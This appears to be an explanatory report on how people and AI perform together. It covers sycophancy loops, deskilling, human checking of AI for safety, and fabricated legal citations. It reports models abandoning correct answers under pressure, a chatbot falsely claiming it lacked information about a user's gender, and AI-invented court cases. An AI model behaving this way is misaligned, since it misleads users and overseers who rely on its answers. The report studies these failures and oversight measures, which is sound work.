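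Other findings are more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy. AI may also help beginners build the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, although it studied only six doctors.

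The loop would be complete only if doctors who had lost skill relied on the AI more and caught fewer of its errors. The Polish study couldn't test this, because it measured procedures without AI. A clinic might not notice the loss of skill. Suppose an AI marks 90% of growths, the doctor accepts all of those marks, and the share of the remaining growths that the doctor finds falls from 50% to 40%. Together they detect 94% of growths instead of 95%, so the loss becomes obvious only when the AI fails or gets worse.

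Doctors might still find more with AI than they once did without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials suggested AI would raise detection, but more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

### Is it a spiral, and what would stop it?

Most of the individual links have some evidence, but the evidence for a spiral is weak. The strongest evidence comes from the delusional conversations, but that sample was small and unusual. Among ordinary users, one-sided advice still brought opposing views closer together, and people did not want ever-increasing agreement. Both findings suggest that *g* is usually below 1, although neither study measured it.

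In conversation, the loop weakens when users get information that doesn't depend on what they already think. People who saw random examples found the number rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. Users could similarly ask for an answer before stating their own view, or check a source the model didn't choose. Quick feedback would help too, since a doctor who learns the biopsy result within a week has less time to build on a mistake.

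In training, developers can reward answers that pass an objective check, such as a test of whether a program works, instead of relying on people's impressions. Where no such check exists, Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing with false beliefs just enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common. They have proved that this works in theory but haven't tested their exact version, which needs a reliable way to detect agreement. The method would also leave any sycophancy from earlier stages in place, so Yang and colleagues want developers to select better training data from the start.

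Clinics could check for skill loss by regularly measuring how doctors perform without the AI. If they chose the AI-free periods at random, they could also separate the AI's effect from the effects of the season or the patients.

Better-trained models would weaken the first two loops, but it isn't clear that recent ones are less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. That is reassuring, but the default GPT-5.4-mini still abandoned many correct answers under pressure. Naveed and Fain raised its accuracy by 22 points with instructions alone, so the tendency can be changed.

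Comparing models over time is also hard because the scores depend on who grades them. *FIGS* (2026) challenged GPT-5.6-Luna's answers to 400 mathematical and medical questions. GPT-4o flagged 93 cases of sycophancy, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged only 40 in the same answers. In about half of the flagged cases, the model had corrected a wrong answer. Harmful changes made up about 12% of the questions when GPT-4o graded and 5% when Gemini did, so a developer could appear to halve its model's sycophancy just by changing the grader.

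## When do people paired with current AI do worse than either alone?

Deference, double-counting and sycophancy can each lead a pair into error, but we can't infer from this how well pairs do overall. Vaccaro and colleagues tried to find out with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. Of the 5,126 papers their search found, 74 met their criteria, which included reporting how well people did alone, how well a machine did alone and how well the two did together. These papers covered 106 experiments and provided 370 results.

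The experiments used different measures, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction, it is:

***g* = (average score of pairs − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If it is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

On average, pairs did worse than whichever member was better alone (*g* = −0.23) but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be about two points and six points. The negative figure therefore doesn't mean that pairs did worse than both members, and the better member must usually have been the machine.

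The average also hides large differences between kinds of experiment.

| Results included | Pairs compared with the better member (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

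The last two rows suggest that the overall figure depends heavily on which experiments researchers ran. If the machine was the better member in roughly 70% of the results, the weighted average of 0.46 and −0.54 is about −0.23, though this is approximate because the real calculation gives more weight to more precise results. A collection of experiments with more skilled people might have produced a positive average. As machines improve and are more often the better member, the average should fall, even if people get no worse at using them.

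Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Another explanation is that an accurate machine leaves people few errors to catch and many right answers to wrongly override. We can't tell from the meta-analysis which matters more, because the experiments also differed in many other ways.

Creative tasks may go better because a person can supply an idea and leave the routine work to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the machine gave a complete answer and the person could only keep or replace it. Three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than the better member alone (*g* = 0.22), but with only four results, this could easily be chance. Giving people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

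The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few could have tested language models like today's. Their results also varied so much that −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular pair.

### What an average leaves out

Nature Human Behaviour, which published the meta-analysis, also released its referees' reports. In the *Peer Review Information*, one referee objected that people supervise machines in hospitals and courts because they worry about rare, serious errors, not because of average performance. The referee had read an earlier version, which covered only 25 papers, but the objection applies to the final one too.

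Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. Ten of them do 100 units of harm each, and the other 90 do one unit each, for a total of 1,090 units. A person who checks the machine's answers prevents five of the serious errors but adds 55 minor ones. The pair makes 150 errors, so it is less accurate than the machine alone, but it does only 645 units of harm. In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that researchers should develop measures that account for how much harm errors do. Their own results still depend on what each experiment measured, which was often accuracy alone.

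A second referee questioned what it means for pairs to beat people alone. A strong machine can raise a weak person's score, the referee argued, but so can Google or Photoshop, and the machine gains nothing. The authors had called this kind of improvement "weak synergy" and renamed it "augmentation". The objection is about more than the name, because people improved most when the machine was the better member of the pair (*g* = 0.74), and they could have achieved much of that improvement just by copying the machine.

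### People who check AI for safety

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tested pairs on questions that someone supervising an AI might face, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task and whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. Other questions tested factual and cultural knowledge. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions.

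Three people answered each question alone. Three others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short justification. Another three worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini 3 Flash. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's decision.

People alone were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. The first column of the table shows how often both were right or wrong on the same questions. The second, calculated from the rates that Shi and colleagues report, shows what happened when people saw Sonnet's candidates.

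| Outcome | People alone | People shown Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| People and Sonnet both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

If the errors in the first column had been independent, people and Sonnet would both have been wrong on 13.0% of questions (37.5% of 34.7%). Neither had seen the other's answers, but some questions were hard for both, so they were actually both wrong on 22.0%.

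With the candidates, people's accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. That is a large drop in the catch rate, and it accounts for the rise in joint errors:

**34.7% × (1 − 0.206) ≈ 27.6%**

On the questions Sonnet got right, people's accuracy rose from about 76% to 84%, which almost made up for the loss on the questions it got wrong. The candidates therefore barely changed overall accuracy, but they made people much more likely to be right and wrong on the same questions as Sonnet, which would make the pair more fragile.

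The researchers showed the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people wouldn't just pick its top candidate. But when that candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time when choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The chatbot chose an answer that made sense only if the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. All three people working alone correctly called this reply deceptive. Sonnet preferred the candidate answer that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw the candidates agreed.

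These comparisons can't prove that the candidates caused the change. The researchers collected the three sets of answers in separate studies and had no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The figures also describe committees of three, and one person might behave differently. Unequal committee sizes can also mislead. Some of Shi and colleagues' early data had about seven answers per question from people working alone and about three from people with help. The larger committees were more accurate because they had more votes, which made the help look harmful, so the researchers discarded those data.

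The questions were also not typical of an AI supervisor's work. The researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%, because combining two sources of answers can't help much if one is nearly perfect. They rejected a test of hidden flaws in computer programs because the model scored 95.8%. Even a perfect human checker could have added only about four points.

People who worked through Gemini's subtasks had a better overall result. They answered 64.5% of questions correctly, about one percentage point more than Gemini alone (roughly 63.4%) and two more than people alone. This is a small case of complementarity, but people's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong still fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

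Much larger gains were possible. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the people working alone would have been right on 78.0% of questions. The researchers tried many automatic ways to choose between them, mostly based on how confident each side was, but confidence was not a good enough guide to who was right. Even when the researchers picked the best version of each method after seeing the results, the methods scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better side alone.

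### Nurses with a misleading prediction

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about the patient. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and test results. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes on the relevant data, or both.

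*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

The measure seems to be based on the difference in concern between the two kinds of patient, so it can fall by more than 100%. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a difference of four points. If that difference shrinks by 100%, they are equally concerned about both, and if it shrinks by 120%, they are slightly more concerned about the patients who are not in danger.

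The harm from the worst predictions was therefore almost twice the benefit from the best. If a system produced only these two kinds, and *p* was the share of good ones, the midpoints of the two ranges would give a break-even point of:

**60*p* = 108(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.64**

A system that was usually right could therefore still help on average. Real systems also make many predictions between these extremes, so 64% is not a suitable target for a hospital.

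The algorithm struggled with some patients whom participants without AI assessed easily, and its misleading predictions led the nurses to misjudge those patients. The notes did little to help. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed the other information even when the notes did not support it.

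Morey and colleagues argue that hospitals should put such systems through what they call joint activity testing. Testers watch people and the machine work together on a range of difficult cases, including some where the machine does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. They report the results for each kind of case separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. These tests are slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on its own. They also can't show how often each kind of case will occur, which a hospital would need to know too. This study recorded levels of concern, mostly from students, so we don't know how often experienced nurses would have treated a patient wrongly.

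### When the advice doesn't get through

People can also fail to benefit from a machine that would have been right. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. Participants had to identify relevant conditions and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or go to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either a chatbot or, in the control group, any source they liked.

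| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group, and *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* reports that they were worse at identifying conditions. This is therefore one of the few studies in which pairs did worse than either the people or the machine alone, at least on one of the two tasks.

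But the comparison favors the models working alone, because they received the full text of each scenario, while the chatbots had only what people told them. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* says that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out details or got them wrong. The models also gave some misleading answers, and small changes in wording, such as whether a headache had come on "suddenly", could change the advice completely. In Science News's *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the mathematician whose laboratory ran the study, says that AI has the knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it.

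Deference doesn't explain this result well, because people who had adopted the answers the models gave alone would have identified far more conditions. The failures came partly from how people described the problem, partly from how the chatbots replied and partly from what people took from a mixture of good and bad suggestions. A model that asked better questions might have prevented some of them. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the figures may be out of date, although even a stronger model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam-style tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do.

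### When people make the answer worse

Some machines are now so accurate that a human check could easily make their answers worse. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

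The researchers at first thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they and the experts who had supplied the problems checked again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra had been right in every such case.

The experts didn't override Astra in this test, but if they had corrected its one real mistake and replaced just two of those correct answers with their own, the final score would have been 48, one lower than Astra's alone.

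An expert with time to investigate a disagreement might not make that mistake. These experts eventually accepted Astra's answers and corrected their own, so the disagreements were useful. The danger is greatest when the person has the final say and treats their own answer as the standard.

The same experts would probably help a weaker agent a great deal. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 both used five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem, a mistake an expert could have spotted. With internet access, GLM solved only 21 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues believe that human feedback would substantially improve even the weakest agents, although they didn't test this.

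People could sometimes find out which errors to look for. In one test, Shi and colleagues asked whether each of several statements about a culture was true, and usually exactly one was. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people working alone were right in 96 of their disagreements with it, and Sonnet was right in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it was right in 133 and people were right in 20. A person who overrode Sonnet only when it marked more than one statement as true would have done well, while one who always kept their own answer would have lost more correct answers than they gained.

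Content creation is another reason to judge pairing by more than decisions. For *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2026), Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent, and the teams made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank. Teams with an AI produced 50% more per worker and wrote better text, but teams of two people chose better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements on X, those from both kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

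People with an AI partner made 62% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated more of the work. Those who delegated more got better text, although the same habit might be called over-reliance in a radiologist. Their advertisements were also more alike, which is a drawback. The study doesn't show complementarity, because no AI worked alone, but people produced much more with an AI than with each other.

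### Planted and natural errors

Studies of the same behaviour can reach opposite conclusions because some researchers plant the machine's errors and others let it answer as it normally would. Shaw and Nave made an assistant give wrong answers on about half the puzzles. In the ChatBench conversations, the AI answered normally and raised people's accuracy by about 21 points.

The most obvious difference between studies is how often the machine is wrong. Suppose people are right 75% of the time alone. With a machine, they are right 92% of the time when it is right (their keep rate) and 35% of the time when it is wrong (their catch rate). If the machine is wrong half the time, the pair scores 63.5%, and researchers report that AI makes people worse. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the pair scores 86.3%, and researchers report that AI helps. The people behave the same way in both studies.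 They would break even with a machine that was right about 70% of the time.

Planted errors can also fall on easier cases than a real machine's errors do. In the safety study, people alone were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If the researchers had planted the same number of errors at random, people alone would have been right on about 62.5% of the affected questions. A drop to 20.6% would then have been a loss of 42 points instead of 16, though people might reject more wrong answers on easy questions, which would reduce the loss. Randomly planted errors can therefore exaggerate how many correct decisions a real machine's errors would turn into wrong ones.

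On the other hand, frequent errors may make people more cautious about using AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

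People lost only a little faith in the tool when they had seen it fail more often. If its past success rate was a fair guide, a turn was worth 45 cents to those who had seen one failure and 25 cents to those who had seen five, yet the second group bid only six cents less. Success also depended on writing a good instruction, so people may have had other reasons to bid low. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, so it can't show whether people who had seen more failures would have caught more of them.

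Some studies, such as the British mammography study, use a real tool's mistakes but include far more of them than a clinic would normally see. Researchers can then learn what happens when the tool misses a cancer, which might otherwise take thousands of scans, but they can't reliably estimate how many cancers a clinic would miss in a year.

When researchers plant errors, they can show the same case to some people with a right answer from the machine and to others with a wrong one, so they know that the advice caused any difference. With natural errors, they may not be able to tell whether people failed because the machine misled them or because the case was hard. A hospital needs studies with planted errors to estimate its keep and catch rates, and studies with natural errors to find out how often its machine is wrong and on which patients.

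### Where each kind of failure has appeared

Pairs most often do worse than their better member when the machine is stronger, the task is to choose an answer and the person has the final say. This can happen even when the machine doesn't make the person perform worse. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, summarised in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, 50 doctors did not diagnose measurably better or worse with a language model than with their usual resources. The model did very well alone, but the doctors didn't benefit from most of its skill.

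Impairment, in which the pair does worse than the person alone, is less common over a whole task. According to Ju and Aral, people did better with AI than alone in 85% of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. Impairment tends to appear when the machine is wrong on cases that people could have handled alone, as with the nurses. It can also be confined to one kind of case. In the safety study, people working alone correctly judged 89.7% of detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot, while people who saw Sonnet's candidates correctly judged 81.2%. People who saw the candidates did better on safe plans, so a test with few unsafe plans could have missed the problem.

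The evidence that pairs do worse than either member alone is thinner. The most striking example is from the safety study's main test set of factual questions, where people alone were right on 80.4%, Sonnet alone on 81.2%, and people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers on only 53.3%. But in both this study and the medical one, the machine that advised people was in effect worse than the one tested alone. The Sonnet that scored 81.2% could search the web, but the one that suggested answers could not. The medical chatbots lacked the full scenarios that the models had when they worked alone.

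The deception questions are a fairer comparison, because web search made no such difference there. People alone scored 46.9%, Sonnet 46.6%, and people with the candidates 42.0%. But the gap between Sonnet and people with the candidates could be chance, and all three scored so low that the results may not carry over to easier questions.

Excess joint errors, by contrast, can occur even when the pair does well. People and Sonnet shared more errors than independent judges would, even when they worked apart, and shared still more when people saw the candidates. The same happened with Gemini's subtasks, although those pairs did slightly better than either member alone. Joint errors rose from 23.4% of questions to about 28.6%, so relying on those people to catch Gemini's mistakes would have been less safe when they were paired, even though the pairs were more accurate.

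## Why do organisations let these errors through?

A wrong answer that gets past one person can still be caught before it hurts anyone, because most organisations have further checks, such as a supervisor, an audit or an appeal. If three independent checks each catch half of the errors that reach them, one error in eight gets through. But the checks are rarely independent, because the same employer decides how much time each person has and whom to blame for mistakes. Each person may also assume that the others have been careful.

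### Time, blame and the second check

Suppose a reviewer has seven hours to approve 200 machine answers, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She can check 42 of them, or 21%. If she picks them at random and accepts the rest, then:

**catch rate = share of cases checked × share of errors that a check catches**

If a proper check catches 80% of errors, the reviewer catches about 17% of errors overall. If her employer doubles the number of cases, that rate halves, however conscientious she is. She could catch more by choosing suspicious answers to check, but only if wrong answers look different from right ones.

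Some employers allow far less time than this. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they rejected over two months. They used software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could hardly have caught an error that only the patient's records would reveal. Cigna said the process was for routine claims and helped it pay doctors faster.

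AI also increases the amount of work to check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve.

A reviewer who suspects an error must also consider what will happen to her if she is wrong. Let *O* be the penalty for overriding a machine that was right, and *A* the penalty for accepting one that was wrong. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she should override the machine only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds:

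***O* / (*O* + *A*)**

A reviewer who wants to minimise her expected penalty will override a machine's answer only if she thinks it is likely enough to be wrong. If her organisation penalises mistaken overrides and mistaken approvals equally, that threshold is 50%. If it penalises a mistaken override four times as heavily, the threshold is 80%, so she will approve many answers that she thinks are probably wrong. If it instead penalises mistaken approvals more heavily, she will reject answers that she thinks are probably right.

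Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that jurors may create such an imbalance. In a 2025 experiment, people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and was being sued. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to go along with the AI when it flags something. The experiment covered only missed disease, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm.

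A second reviewer helps less if each reviewer relies on the other. Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues tested this in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) by having 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Towards the end, people who could see a robot's marks found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups had searched the boards about equally thoroughly, so those with the robot may have looked without paying full attention. A junior reviewer has a further reason to let an answer through if questioning it would mean contradicting a senior colleague.

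Some workplaces do catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score.

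### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

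One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error.

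Sometimes the nearest person could have prevented the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver deserved some blame, but her job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself, and Bainbridge said people can't sustain that kind of monitoring. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

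If an organisation can treat an error as resolved once it has punished the operator, it has less reason to improve the display or reduce the workload, and the next operator is likely to make the same mistake.

### The Post Office and its computer

The British Post Office blamed people for losses that may never have happened. From 1999 it installed an accounting system called Horizon, now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them responsible when Horizon reported a shortfall. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases.

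Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £75,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Several checks could have prevented her conviction.

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Helpline | She reported discrepancies, but nobody found the cause. |
| Audit | Auditors compared her cash with Horizon's figure, so they assumed that the figure was right. |
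| Prosecutor | The Post Office was both the supposed victim and the prosecutor, and did not disclose everything it should have about Horizon's faults. |
| Expert witness | A Fujitsu engineer defended the system without telling the court about bugs he knew of. |
| Trial | Her lawyers argued that Horizon was unreliable, but the court refused to stop the case. |

The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others. It found no proof that the shortage at her branch was missing money rather than a Horizon error, though it did not trace the shortage to a particular bug.

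The law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed this requirement, and courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters needed such evidence to defend themselves, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it.

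This presumption is unsafe even when the computer is very reliable. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the computer creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes 14 real ones, half of all shortfalls are false, even though the computer gets 99.99% of accounts right. Investigators look mainly at branches with shortfalls, so the computer's overall accuracy is little help in judging the cases in front of them.

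Many subpostmasters also said that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having problems. Each case then looked like the work of one dishonest or careless person, although comparing complaints from different branches could have revealed a fault.

### Court papers that cite invented cases

A language model can make a false claim look authoritative by putting it in proper legal form. In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls such fake citations AI's best-known legal mistake.

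Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It had 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people without lawyers. The database generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a court never mentioned.

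The problem may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline mostly to better AI. The unfinished fourth quarter had 117 by late November. The recent figures will probably rise, because he keeps finding older decisions. Of the 1,622 cases he added in 2026, only 1,390 were from that year. He thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

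Li and colleagues explain why careful reading isn't enough to catch a fake citation. A reference to an invented case can look exactly like a reference to a real one, so a reviewer has to look outside the document. Adding reviewers who read only the document doesn't help.

In one American case, the invented material came from the court itself. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a challenge to a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and colleges. In July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, attributed phrases to the law that it didn't contain, and cited statements from four people who did not appear in the record.

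Wingate later explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The draft then went onto the public record by mistake, without his office's usual review. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, but the court replaced the order without explanation, backdated the new version and called the errors "clerical". The new version still cited a case that did not exist, and Mississippi Today, a local news organisation, questioned the citation that month.

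In October 2026, 15 months after the first order, an appeals court cancelled a later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. The challengers lost their protection without a ruling on whether the law was constitutional. The court acted partly because of the invented material and partly because it thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions.

An English case shows a similar chain that stopped in time. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, Sweeting (2026) rejected two people's appeals against extradition to Romania. The appeals depended on whether courts should still follow a 2008 decision about how to treat sentences for several offences. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) argued that they should, and cited two cases that did not exist.

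Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that a Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) lawyer failed to check fake AI-generated cases properly. A junior barrister then repeated them in another document, and nobody noticed they were fake when the court decided whether to allow the appeals. The mistake came to light before the main hearing, and the judge found that it had not affected the result.

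Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports the CPS as saying that AI may have been the immediate source of the hallucinated citations, but that the "operative cause" was human error. Blaming human error is fairer here than at Three Mile Island, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. But it doesn't explain why the citations also got past the barrister and the judge. The barrister may have assumed that the CPS had checked them, and the judge may have assumed that the lawyers had.

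### Papers that their authors may not understand

In research, an author may be unable to check work that carries their own name. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules to deal with this. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may submit at most five papers, and each paper must come with a video in which an author explains the work. The submissions and their authors' names are public. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

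The video makes authors do some of the checking that reviewers would otherwise do, and making names public puts authors' reputations at risk. But an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and a good explanation doesn't prove that a result is correct. The limit of five probably affects few people. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the previous two conferences received. There might have been more without the rules. Unless the conference also has twice as many reviewers, each paper will get about half as much reviewing time.

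### When every office makes the same mistake

If many organisations use the same model, they can all get the same case wrong. Suppose every bank wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the banks' errors are independent, the chance that five banks all reject the same good applicant is about one in three million. If all five always follow the same model, the chance is one in 20. Each bank's error rate is 5% either way, so none of them would see a difference in its own records.

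Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this shared dependence "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), they prove that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to the firm that hires them. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Recruiters normally rank the candidates correctly, but 25% of the time they put the best one last. The two firms' recruiters make this mistake independently. An algorithm makes this mistake only 7% of the time, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The table shows how many points a firm gains on average.

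| Firm's own method | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Algorithm | 7.86 | 7.15 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each gains 7.15 points, slightly less than the 7.19 it would have gained if both had kept their recruiters. With recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired only if both firms make the mistake, which happens 6.25% of the time (25% of 25%). The best candidate goes unhired 7% of the time with the shared algorithm.

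The loss in this example is tiny, and an algorithm with an error rate below 6.25% would remove it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that monoculture can do harm, but not that it usually does. The best arrangement in the example is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other recruiters, since both firms then overlook the best candidate less than 2% of the time, but the firm with recruiters would gain by switching to the algorithm.

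An organisation that buys different models may still get many of the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

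Some of this agreement is natural, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. When the official answer is wrong, models that answer correctly will also seem to share an error. The models are old by late-2026 standards, but the results are still a reason to doubt that a second model will catch most of the first one's errors.

Organisations may not know how much they depend on the same model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems that companies build on other companies' general-purpose models. The builders may struggle to get technical information about the underlying model, which makes it harder for employers to oversee the system.

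### Is human oversight the answer?

Many laws respond to these problems by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment and education. Developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name.

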